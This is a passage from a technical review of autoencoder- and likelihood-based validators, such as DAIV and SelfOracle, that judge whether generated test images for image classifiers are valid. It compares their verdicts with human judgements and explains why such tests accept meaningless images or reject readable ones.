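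*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) combines the two kinds of score. It trains a decoder to rebuild the image from the classifier's own features, then applies a threshold to the pixel distance. An attack that disturbs those features also spoils the reconstruction, so a tiny change to the image can produce a large error. This makes attacks easier to detect, but a large error again shows that the classifier was disturbed, not whether the picture is readable.

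### Two meanings of reconstruction accuracy

Researchers use "reconstruction accuracy" both for how closely the rebuilt pixels match and for how well a classifier copes with the rebuilt data. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, measured both on tables of records instead of images. For the second kind they trained one classifier on the original records and another on the rebuilt ones, and took the difference in accuracy:

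δ = accuracy(original) − accuracy(rebuilt).

The two measures can rank datasets in opposite orders. On Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest types from map data, the VAE reproduced 97% of the variance in the numerical columns and 99.99% of the categorical entries. These figures were among the best for the six datasets, yet the loss of classification accuracy was the largest, at 4.2 percentage points. On a small German credit dataset, the VAE reproduced only 79% of the variance and 74% of the categorical entries, but the loss was 1 point. That dataset has only about 200 test records, so 1 point is about two records.

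The difference δ also describes a whole dataset, not individual records. If rebuilding makes 5% of the records newly wrong and another 5% newly right, the changes cancel out and δ is zero. Meng's detector avoids this by comparing each image with its own reconstruction.

Neither kind of accuracy on clean data establishes that an attack's outputs are valid. He and colleagues used the VAE to attack three classifiers per dataset by changing the codes of real records. They then checked separately for outliers among the changed codes, using distance from the average training code, adjusted for the spread of the codes. On Covertype, 27% to 36% of the attack's outputs were outliers, even though the VAE reconstructed real records excellently. On the German credit data, where reconstructions were worst, 0% to 5% were outliers. An attack may move a code to a region that no clean record occupies, and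 accuracy on clean data does not measure how well the decoder works there.

### Setting the threshold with a second dataset

DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) is Riccio and Tonella's name for the validator from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. It uses An and Cho's reconstruction probability. To find a threshold, Dola and colleagues scored the real dataset together with an unrelated one that has the same image size but different categories. They paired MNIST with FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and paired SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from colour photographs, with CIFAR-10.

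They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest *F-measure*:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of rejected images that come from the unrelated dataset, and recall is the share of the unrelated dataset that the test rejects. On SVHN, the test at its chosen threshold rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and accepted 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 images. The test sets have 26,032 and 10,000 images, so the test wrongly rejected about 625 house numbers and correctly rejected 9,381 CIFAR-10 images. Precision and recall are both about 94%, which gives the reported F-measure of 0.94. On MNIST, the test rejected 0.3% of the digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing images, for an F-measure of 0.99.

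These error rates apply to clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, which altered digits don't resemble. When the scores of two datasets barely overlap, a wide range of thresholds separates them almost equally well. Adversarial digits may have scores within that range, so a small shift in the threshold could change the verdict on many of them while hardly affecting the F-measure. The dataset sizes also matter, because adding unrelated images raises precision even if the test doesn't change. The SVHN figure is also somewhat inflated, because Dola, Dwyer and Soffa tried several VAE designs and kept the one with the highest F-measure against CIFAR-10.

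The method can fail if the second dataset overlaps with the real one. Riccio and Tonella warn that the threshold will then produce many false alarms. For ImageNet, they chose CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

### Setting the threshold by a false-alarm rate

The other common method needs only clean images. The user decides what share of valid images the test may reject and sets the threshold to match. Meng did this with held-out images, allowing each MNIST detector to reject 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, he allowed 0.5% for the pixel-based detector and 1% for each of the other two. An image is discarded if any detector rejects it, so the combined rate could reach 2.5%. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, partly because the images were also rebuilt before they reached the classifier.

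*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which fits a smooth curve to the reconstruction errors on its training images and uses the curve to set the threshold. SelfOracle was originally a monitor for self-driving cars, and Riccio and Tonella later used it to validate test images. Its developers trained autoencoders on camera frames from normal driving in a simulator, then added rain, snow, fog and darkness to the simulation. A rising reconstruction error was meant to warn that the car might soon crash or leave the road. With the error averaged over several frames, SelfOracle predicted 77% of these events up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

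The curve is a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive values and has a long right tail. Its density for an error e is

f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α),

where α controls the shape, β the scale, and Γ(α) makes the total probability 1. The program chooses the α and β that make the observed errors most likely. If F(e) is the share of the distribution at or below e, the threshold for a false-alarm rate ε is

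θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε).

Stocco and Calzana justify fitting a Gamma distribution by assuming that each pixel's error is roughly normal, which would make the mean of the squared errors roughly Gamma-distributed. In one example they obtained α = 15 and β = 392. Thirty independent, equally variable pixel errors would produce an α of 15, but a camera frame has thousands of pixels, so either a few pixels dominate the total or many errors rise and fall together. The curve may still fit well, as it did in their example, but the assumption of normal errors does not guarantee that it is accurate far out in the tail, where the threshold lies.

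Suppose the errors of 10,000 clean images follow this fitted curve, which has a mean of about 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, and the test should reject about 100 of the images. For a rate of 0.01%, the threshold is about 0.086, and the test should reject about one. A count near 100 would be decent evidence that the 1% rate is right. The 0.01% rate is almost impossible to confirm with 10,000 images, because even if it is exactly right, more than a third of such samples would contain no rejected images.

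Neither rate measures how many invalid images the test accepts. If an attack produces unreadable images with errors around 0.075, the 1% threshold rejects most of them and the 0.01% threshold accepts most. If their errors are around 0.04, both thresholds accept nearly all of them. Clean images can't show which case applies, so estimating the share of invalid images accepted requires collecting images known to be invalid, preferably from the same generator, and scoring them too.

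In the driving study, Stocco and Calzana reported results for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%, and found that at lower rates both detections and false alarms fell to nearly zero. Riccio and Tonella nevertheless set SelfOracle to 0.01%, reasoning that most images in the original test sets are normal by construction, which makes the test very permissive. Of 100 SVHN images from DeepXplore, SelfOracle accepted 99 and DAIV 51, although the two VAEs had similar designs and the same training data. Riccio and Tonella attribute the gap mainly to differences in training, but the thresholds also use different criteria. SelfOracle rejects an image if its error is extreme for a house number, while DAIV rejects it if its score is more typical of CIFAR-10 than of house numbers.

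### What DAIV found in three generators

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used DAIV to measure how many images from existing generators fall outside the training distribution. They call the rejected images invalid, meaning unlike the training data.

The experiments used four MNIST classifiers with about 99% accuracy and four SVHN classifiers with 95% to 96% accuracy. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic generated the test inputs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 randomly chosen test images per dataset. DeepConcolic, which alternates between running the network and solving for inputs that would activate additional neurons, started from a single image and ran for up to 12 hours.

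DAIV rejected 42% of the generated images on average, but the share depended heavily on the edit and the classifier. The table shows the MNIST results for DAIV and a second validator based on PixelCNN++. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, so it computes an explicit probability density for the image without reconstructing it.

| Generator and edit | Rejected by the VAE | Rejected by PixelCNN++ |
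|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, lighting | 94% and 63% for two classifiers, under 1% for the other two | a high share |
| DeepXplore, occlusion by a patch | over 90% | a high share |
| DeepXplore, blackout of small squares | under 1% | none |
| DLFuzz, faint noise | 36–46% for three classifiers, under 1% for the fourth | all |
| DeepConcolic | all | all |

On SVHN, the VAE rejected 9% to 20% of the DLFuzz images, while PixelCNN++ rejected more than 60%. Both again rejected every DeepConcolic image. Unlike on MNIST, DeepXplore's occlusion and blackout images had more rejections than its lighting images.

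PixelCNN++ had almost the same error rates as the VAE on the datasets used to set the thresholds. Its F-measures were 0.99 on MNIST and 0.92 on SVHN. It rejected 0.14% of the MNIST digits and 2% of the house numbers, and accepted 0.56% of the clothing and 10.66% of the CIFAR-10 images. Yet for one MNIST classifier, the VAE accepted over 99% of the DLFuzz images and PixelCNN++ accepted none. A high F-measure on digits and clothing evidently doesn't determine whether a validator will accept digits with faint noise. The 42% therefore applies to one VAE and one set of thresholds, and another validator could have produced a very different figure from the same images.

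The study also compared the coverage of the accepted and rejected images, using neuron coverage and three finer measures of how widely a set of tests exercises the neurons. Across all classifiers, generators and measures, the rejected images matched or exceeded the accepted ones 72% of the time. A third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted images, so its rejected images met this criterion automatically. For the other two generators, the figure is about 60% based on the published tables, including a few ties at zero.

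On the smallest MNIST classifier, which has 52 neurons, the first 100 accepted images from DLFuzz activated 24 neurons and the first 100 rejected images activated 23. With DeepXplore, adding 100 rejected images to 100 accepted ones raised the number of activated neurons from 36 to 42. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) later proposed a coverage measure that filters out images unlike the training data before counting.

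### Putting the score into the generator

Discarding rejected images wastes the time spent producing them, so Dola, Dwyer and Soffa also built the VAE's score into DeepXplore. The original program changes an image step by step to increase an objective J, which rewards wrong labels and neuron coverage. The new version increases

J(x) + λR(x),

where R is the reconstruction probability and λ sets its weight. At each step the program works out which pixel changes raise this sum fastest, applies them within the limits of the chosen edit, and scores the image again. It keeps an image only if the classifier gets it wrong and R is above the threshold, and gives up on a seed after 30 steps.

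Starting from 200 seeds per dataset, the new version produced 5.6 times as many accepted images on MNIST as DeepXplore with the same filter added, and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The difference was largest for the smallest MNIST classifier, where the new version produced 29 accepted images and the filtered DeepXplore produced one. The average time per accepted image fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7, and coverage was at least as high for all eight classifiers.

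Every image in the output passes the VAE's test only because the program discards those that fail. The increase in the number of passing images is real progress if the VAE classifies them correctly. However, a search that raises R can also succeed by finding images that the VAE scores too highly, and R cannot be used to detect them. Checking the output requires an assessment that the search did not optimise against, such as PixelCNN++ scores or the judgement of a few people who can read digits.

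## How often reconstruction tests agree with people

A reconstruction test whose threshold was set with clean images, or with an unrelated dataset, may not reject the same images that people find unreadable. Riccio and Tonella compared two such tests, DAIV and SelfOracle, with human judgement on images from five generators. The tests agreed with people 78% of the time on average. A program that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88% of the time, because people judged most of the images valid. Riccio and Tonella nevertheless call the tests' agreement with people a good match, and other researchers have relied on this result. For example, *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025), which proposes a measure of test-data quality, uses SelfOracle to check its images and cites SelfOracle's "high agreement" with people.

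### Design of the study

Riccio and Tonella collected 100 images from each generator that fooled a LeNet classifier of MNIST digits, and another 100 that fooled an All-CNN-A classifier of SVHN house numbers. They also collected 20 that fooled a VGG16 classifier of ImageNet photographs from each generator except DeepJanus, which has no model of photographed objects, for a total of 1,080 images. To save computing time, they used one expected class per dataset: the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and pizza for ImageNet.

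The human judges were 220 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each had an approval rate above 95% on earlier work and had to pass an attention check, an image with an obvious answer. Two workers judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or answered that the image showed no handwritten digit or house number. For ImageNet, they chose one of four answers: pizza, the class the classifier had returned, "another real-world object" or "no real-world objects".

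An image counted as valid if both workers gave it a class, and as invalid if both said it didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped the 166 images on which the workers disagreed about validity, which left 914. The rule was lenient in that an image counted as valid even if the two workers read different digits in it. The survey also did not ask how confident the workers were, although the study's definition of validity requires a confident label. Valid images did not have to show the expected class, and on SVHN only 38% of them still showed a 5.

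The table gives the percentage of images that each test and the workers accepted. The tests' percentages cover all images, but the workers' percentages cover only images on which both workers agreed.

| Dataset | Generator | DAIV | SelfOracle | People | Images on which both workers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 93% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
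| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 68% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 73% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 74% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 75% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 76% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
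| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, the tests accepted 84% of the images and people accepted 88%, but the two often rejected different images. The study's significance test would not detect this disagreement because it compares only how many images each accepted.

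### Agreement compared with accepting everything

Riccio and Tonella published a confusion table to compare verdicts image by image. For each generator, it gives the number of valid images that a test accepted and rejected, and the same two counts for invalid images. Agreement, which the study calls accuracy, is the share of images on which the test and the people gave the same verdict.

The study reports these counts only by generator. The figures below are pooled across generators for each dataset and include the result for a rule that accepts every image.

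| Dataset | Rule | Agreement with people | Invalid images caught | Valid images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (478 images) | DAIV | 67% | 0 of 19 | 321 of 459 (70%) |
| | SelfOracle | 83% | 0 of 19 | 399 of 459 (87%) |
| | Accept everything | 96% | 0 of 19 | 459 of 459 |
| SVHN (366 images) | DAIV | 70% | 40 of 70 | 218 of 296 (74%) |
| | SelfOracle | 76% | 29 of 70 | 249 of 296 (84%) |
| | Accept everything | 81% | 0 of 70 | 296 of 296 |
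| ImageNet (70 images) | DAIV | 91% | 0 of 6 | 64 of 64 |
| | SelfOracle | 91% | 0 of 6 | 64 of 64 |
| | Accept everything | 91% | 0 of 6 | 64 of 64 |

On all three datasets, neither test did better than accepting every image. On ImageNet, both tests accepted every image. On MNIST, they rejected many readable digits but no unreadable ones, so filtering with DAIV would have raised the share of invalid images from 4.0% to 5.6%.

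Riccio and Tonella calculated the headline figure of 78% by averaging agreement over the generators in each dataset, then over the three datasets and both tests, so the 70 ImageNet images count as much as the 478 from MNIST. Their conference slides list agreement of 75% for DAIV and 82% for SelfOracle. The slides also show that 88% of the images were valid, so a test that accepted every image would agree with people on 88% of them.

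A test can fall short of this baseline and still be useful. Suppose that 20 of 500 images are invalid, and a test catches 16 of them and keeps 432 of the 480 valid images. It agrees with people on 448 images, or 90%, while accepting every image gives 96% agreement. But only 4 of the 436 images it accepts are invalid, or 0.9% instead of 4%. A tester with plenty of images would willingly lose 48 valid ones for that reduction. The agreement rate alone doesn't show this trade-off, so a study should report both the share of invalid images caught and the share of valid images kept, with the number of images used to calculate each.

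Even these two shares can mislead when they pool several generators, because a test that rejects everything from one generator catches all of its invalid images without distinguishing them from the valid ones. On SVHN, DAIV caught 57% of the invalid images and rejected only 26% of the valid ones. Of the 40 invalid images it caught, 30 came from DeepJanus, and it rejected all 76 of the DeepJanus images that the workers agreed on, including 46 that people could read. SelfOracle rejected 75 of those 76, which included all 29 of the invalid images it caught.

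DAIV's other 10 correct rejections were house numbers generated by DeepXplore. DAIV rejected 10 of the 16 invalid ones (63%) and 31 of the 52 valid ones (60%), which is about as good as rejecting three in five images at random. On DeepXplore's MNIST digits, both tests did worse than random. They accepted all 18 unreadable images, while DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 readable ones and SelfOracle rejected 60.

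Neither test rejected a clearly larger share of invalid images than of valid ones for any generator on any dataset. The pooled SVHN figures look better because DeepJanus had both the highest rejection rate and the most unreadable images, so they mostly reflect how well the tests distinguish DeepJanus images from the others.

### Three disagreements

According to Riccio and Tonella, much of the disagreement arises because people consider whether an image belongs to the task, while the tests measure how similar it is to the training images.

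On MNIST, most of the readable digits that the tests rejected were ones whose black backgrounds DeepXplore or DLFuzz had lightened to grey. The other three generators kept the background black, and the tests accepted at least 90% of their images. But the grey background doesn't explain why the tests accepted DeepXplore's unreadable digits.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* had earlier reported that 42% of generated images are invalid, but it relied on DAIV and had no human judges. When Riccio and Tonella showed DLFuzz's digits to people, both workers accepted 99 of the 100 and disagreed about the last, while DAIV accepted only 37%. Among the MNIST images that the workers agreed on, DAIV rejected 138, and people had rejected none of them. The 42% may still be a fair estimate of how many images differ from the training data, but it is probably much too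 high as an estimate of how many DLFuzz images people can't read. The human study did not include DeepConcolic, whose images DAIV always rejected, so it provides no evidence about that generator.

On SVHN, the tests rejected DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers because they look so different from the colour photographs the autoencoders were trained on. People ignored the missing colour and read 46 of the 76 digits.

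On ImageNet, both tests made the opposite mistake, accepting some images in which people found no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella had connected Sinvad to BigGAN, a large GAN trained on photographs, and these images were patchworks of unrelated elements. They explain that the autoencoders had learned so many small visual features from ImageNet that they could rebuild almost any image, including one whose parts made no sense together. People also had difficulty judging Sinvad's images. The two workers disagreed about 10 of the 20 and rejected 4 of the others.

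### Limits of the evidence

The study contains few invalid images, especially outside SVHN: 19 on MNIST, 18 of them from DeepXplore, and 6 on ImageNet. A test that catches 15% of invalid images on average would miss all 19 about 5% of the time, and a test that catches 39% would miss all 6 about as often. The zeros in the table therefore rule out good detection on MNIST, at least for images like DeepXplore's, but are weak evidence about ImageNet.

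Dropping disputed images also removed the cases that were probably hardest to judge. This hardly matters on MNIST, where the workers disagreed about 22 images, but on SVHN they disagreed about 134 of 500. The published acceptance rates imply that if all 134 counted as invalid, agreement on SVHN would be 58% for DAIV, 60% for SelfOracle and 59% for accepting everything. Both tests would then roughly match the simple rule of accepting everything instead of trailing it. Two workers per image are too few to distinguish an image that half of all people could read from one that a single careless worker misjudged.

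The comparison is also limited because it used only one class per dataset. A reconstruction test may treat a 1 quite differently from a 5. An and Cho's autoencoder, for example, rebuilt 1s well without having seen any in training. The sample is even narrower for ImageNet, where pizza was the only class used out of a thousand.

The classifiers are also old. Riccio and Tonella mention their earlier finding that images that fool a high-quality classifier are more likely to be invalid than images that fool a poor one, so the share of invalid images might be higher with a current classifier. Accepting every image would then agree with people less often. DAIV and SelfOracle would score higher relative to that rule only if they caught some of the additional invalid images. Their results on DeepXplore give little reason to expect this, but nobody has repeated the full comparison with stronger classifiers.

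### Later comparisons

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) collected new images and human labels for *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*. They randomly drew 100 seed images from MNIST, not limited to 5s, and 100 from the Udacity dataset of photographs taken through a car's windscreen. They ran DLFuzz, Sinvad and DeepXplore, treating DeepXplore's three kinds of edit separately. Two of four volunteers judged each image, and a third person decided when they disagreed. For the driving photographs, the volunteers judged whether a camera was likely to capture such a scene on a real road.

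DAIV did worse than in the original study. With the counts pooled by dataset, it agreed with people on 51% of the MNIST images, while accepting every image would have given 84%. It caught 10 of the 81 invalid digits and rejected 176 of the 419 valid ones. On the driving photographs, it agreed with people 60% of the time, compared with 75% for accepting every image, and caught none of the 125 invalid images. The study also tried PixelCNN++ and two validators that measure distances between learned features, but on MNIST none of the three did better than accepting every image.

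The experiment confirmed the disagreement about DLFuzz: people accepted 92% of its digits, while DAIV accepted 26%. The results also complicate the explanation based on grey backgrounds. DAIV accepted 86 of 100 digits to which DeepXplore had applied its lighting effect, but only 2 of 100 with a small patch over part of the image. People accepted 96 of the 100 patched digits. When DeepXplore scattered tiny rectangles over the digits, DAIV accepted all 100 and people rejected 20. The kind of edit evidently affected DAIV's results more than readability did.

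Sinvad's results differed greatly between the two human studies. In the original, the workers accepted every MNIST image on which they agreed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people accepted only 52 of 100 MNIST images and rejected all 100 driving images, which were badly blurred. DAIV accepted all 200. The second study's wider range of digits may explain part of the difference on MNIST, but its classifier and judges were also different. A generator's rate of valid images can apparently change a lot with the setup, so a result from one study can't replace checking a new batch.

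Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, used human labels to set the threshold for reconstruction error, which gave the test a better chance of agreeing with people. They used two sets of altered images that no one had selected for fooling a classifier. The first contained photographs of power equipment to which an image-editing model had added rain, fog or snow. The second contained CIFAR-10 images with changes such as frost or lower contrast. People had judged 54% of the first set to be valid, meaning acceptable alterations of the original, and 81% of the second to be valid, meaning that the images kept their original label.

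The threshold was the one that agreed most often with people on a labelled part of each dataset. Since the options include a threshold that accepts every image, the test should rarely do much worse than accepting everything. The published averages imply that the test agreed with people on about 75% of the remaining images, compared with 67% for accepting everything. It kept nearly all the valid images, but roughly a quarter of the images it accepted were invalid, down from a third before filtering. Reconstruction error therefore helped somewhat to identify invalid images in these datasets, but not enough to replace inspection.

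*DEEPNAQQAL* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested DAIV and SelfOracle on the original MNIST and SVHN images and found the same agreement for each generator as in the original confusion table. The 2023 study reports in one place that SelfOracle accepted 85% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, but in another that it accepted all 99 on which the workers agreed. The new results match the second figure. If the first were right, SelfOracle's agreement on MNIST would fall from 83% to about 81%.

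The group also expanded the ImageNet set to 480 images, with 120 from each of the four generators, and recruited 96 new judges. Averaged over the generators, DAIV agreed with people 94% of the time and SelfOracle 93%. All the images from DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations were valid, so accepting every image would have given 100% agreement on that half of the set. On Sinvad's images, agreement was 77% for DAIV and 76% for SelfOracle. Maryam and colleagues report only agreement, so we can't tell how many of Sinvad's incoherent images the tests rejected.

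In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Riccio and three co-authors recruited 364 people to judge the images instead of using automatic validators of this kind. They reasoned that such validators check only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it has kept its label.

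## Why a reconstruction test can accept bad images and reject good ones

Training lowers an autoencoder's error on clean images, but nothing in ordinary training raises the error on other images. As a result, the autoencoder also learns to rebuild some examples far from its training examples, which *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls *outlier reconstruction*. This can happen for several reasons, and each needs its own control.

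### Extrapolation beyond the clean images

Suppose all the clean data lie on the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) in the plane. A linear autoencoder compresses each point to the average of its two coordinates, z = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the decoder returns (z, z). This projects every point onto the diagonal line through the segment, so clean points have zero error. The point (0.5, 0.1) has the code 0.3 and is reconstructed as (0.3, 0.3), with an error of √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. The point (100, 100) is reconstructed exactly, with zero error, although it is 140 units from the nearest clean point. A test with an error threshold of 0.1 would therefore accept (100, 100) and reject (0.5, 0.1), which is only 0.28 units from the nearest clean point.

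Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that any fully trained linear autoencoder has this defect. They begin with PCA. Let V be a matrix whose d columns are the main directions of the data, at right angles to each other and of length 1, so that VᵀV = I. PCA rebuilds a point x, written as a row of numbers, as xVVᵀ. For any combination of the main directions, a = cVᵀ, this gives

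aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The reconstruction error is zero however large c is. Moving outwards from the outer edge of the projected data gives points far from all the clean points. A fully trained linear autoencoder uses the same directions as PCA, so the proof covers it too.

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off. Bouman and Heskes argue that few units switch beyond the edge of the data, so the network extrapolates linearly there. They trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional artificial data and found regions of almost perfect reconstruction well outside the data. When the data formed two clusters, one such region lay in the gap between the clusters. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, extrapolated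 less, but one still reconstructed points in parts of the gap between two clusters better than it reconstructed many clean points.

Pixel values are limited, so no image corresponds to (100, 100), but an all-white MNIST image is still 28 units from an all-black one, which leaves plenty of room for extrapolation. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. This let them decode a grid of codes and measure how well the autoencoder rebuilt each image. At the code (−4.2, −5.2), the decoder drew a shape that shared features with the training digits but was not recognisably any of them. The autoencoder rebuilt this shape with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least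 1.61 for the training images.

These gaps arise partly because the shapes came out of the decoder, so two numbers can describe them exactly, whereas a handwritten digit has more detail than two numbers can capture. The experiment still shows that a reconstruction test can rank a meaningless picture as more normal than every training image.

The failure also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Another low-error region contained only 1s with an unusual slant, which a reader would accept. A tester therefore has to check each trained autoencoder separately. Bouman and Heskes recommend looking for meaningless images that the autoencoder rebuilds well. If the code is short, the tester can decode a grid of points between and beyond the codes of clean images, then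 inspect the decoded images with the lowest errors. Longer codes require an automatic search.

### Too much capacity and too little

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, relate wrong acceptances and false alarms to the range of images that an autoencoder can produce. For example, suppose one class of clean data lies on the horizontal axis of a plane and another on the vertical axis. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can keep only one direction. If it keeps the horizontal one, it returns the clean point (0, 1) as (0, 0), and the error of 1 may cause a false alarm. With a two-number code, it can rebuild both axes, but because it is linear, it then also rebuilds every sum of points on them, including (1, 1), which belongs to neither class.

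Yamaç and colleagues call the wrong acceptance *join blindness*. A nonlinear autoencoder can in principle rebuild only the two axes, but a low error on clean data does not guarantee that it will. They suggest that this is why a 1 can pass a model trained on 4s, 5s and 7s. An and Cho's autoencoder rebuilt 1s well without having seen any, which is consistent with this explanation. Yamaç and colleagues use the term *meet preference* when a model with too little capacity keeps what the classes have in common and loses the details specific to each.

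As a remedy, Yamaç and colleagues add altered copies of clean images to the training and move each reconstruction towards the clean image and away from the altered copy. They report better detection on standard benchmarks, but their guarantee covers only alterations close to those used in training, and an attack may change images in some other way.

To find false alarms caused by lost detail, a tester can score held-out clean images separately for each class and, where possible, for each style within a class. If one class makes up a tenth of the data and accounts for all the false alarms, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% means the test rejects 10% of that class's clean images.

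### Familiar parts in a meaningless arrangement

According to Riccio and Tonella, reconstruction tests accepted incoherent ImageNet patchworks because the autoencoders had learned to rebuild almost any small visual feature. How these features are arranged may hardly affect the score. An autoencoder for photographs typically rebuilds each part of the picture mainly from the corresponding part of the code, and the squared error of an image is the sum of the errors of its patches. If the decoder rebuilt each patch entirely on its own, shuffling the patches would not change the total.

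Bouman and Heskes review two related explanations from earlier work. The autoencoder may learn an "identical shortcut" and copy whatever it receives, or it may learn low-level features that training images share with unrelated images. A short enough code prevents copying, but meaningless shapes still passed when Bouman and Heskes used a code of two numbers.

*Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) attributes the faithful reconstruction of anomalous patterns to the squared error used in training, because large feature values dominate that error. The proposed loss compresses these values. On MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial inspection photographs, the resulting score ranks a randomly chosen defective item as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one 99.0% of the time. Reconstruction can therefore work very well when the clean images show a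 limited range of manufactured objects. ImageNet photographs are much less regular, since they differ widely in content and layout.

A direct control is to cut held-out clean photographs into square patches, shuffle the patches within each photograph, and score the results. If the reconstruction errors hardly change, the test measures local texture and is a poor check of whether the picture makes sense. A large increase is harder to interpret, because shuffling also creates sharp edges where unrelated patches meet. Drawing the same thin grid along the cuts in both the shuffled and unshuffled copies makes the comparison fairer. Trying several patch sizes also helps, since larger patches leave fewer seams and preserve more of each object.

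### Higher density for unrelated images

It may seem safer to use a model that computes the density of an image directly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They used Glow, a *flow* model, which turns an image into random-looking numbers through reversible steps and can therefore calculate the image's density under the model exactly. They reported the density in bits per dimension,

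b(x) = −log₂ p(x) / n,

where n is the number of values in the image and a lower b means a higher density.

| Training data | Clean test images | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values, so the difference in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model gave house numbers a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as that of new photographs from its own dataset. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few unusual images do not explain the difference. Models trained on CelebA also gave higher densities to SVHN, and models trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density.

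The problem also occurs in other generative models. A VAE and a PixelCNN, the forerunner of PixelCNN++, also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and to MNIST than to FashionMNIST. For a simplified kind of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

A normal distribution shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose a model describes each of 3,072 values by an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared values of a typical sample add up to about 3,072, while those of unrelated data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 add up to about 768. The unrelated data's log-density under the model is therefore higher by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152, which makes the density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times as high. Yet the model would almost never generate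 such data, because they lie close to the peak of the density, where there is very little volume.

For this reason, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* tests DAIV on MNIST and SVHN instead of CIFAR-10. Models trained on those two datasets do not have the problem, according to the paper. That choice keeps the problem out of the experiment but does not help someone who needs to validate images of animals and vehicles. If unrelated images score higher than clean ones, no threshold that rejects low scores can accept the clean images and reject the unrelated ones.

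Dola, Dwyer and Soffa cite work on likelihood ratios as one attempt to fix this. The method divides an image's density by its density under a second model that captures mainly background statistics, so an image that scores well only because it is smooth should lose its advantage. Theis's score does something similar in theory by subtracting the length of the shortest program that produces the image. *Normalised autoencoders* instead derive a probability distribution from the reconstruction error. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* aims to make the error rise as the density of the training data falls, so the autoencoder has to learn the distribution and not just how to rebuild the examples.

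Anyone using these proposals still needs to score unrelated datasets. The control should include several, some smoother and some more detailed than the clean images, and at least one that was not used to choose the model or threshold. A single easy comparison, such as digits with clothing, may not reveal the problem.

### Circular validation

If a decoder produces an image dec(z) and the matching encoder recovers z, the reconstruction error is zero whatever the image shows. Attacks that alter a latent code produce only decoder outputs, so a low error from the same VAE is expected and is not evidence that the images are valid.

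Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) altered ImageNet photographs in the latent space of the VAE from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in *Latent Transfer Attack*. They showed eight people one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. The study used 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks.

| Images | Judged original |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% |
| DiffAttack, based on a diffusion model | 57.0% |
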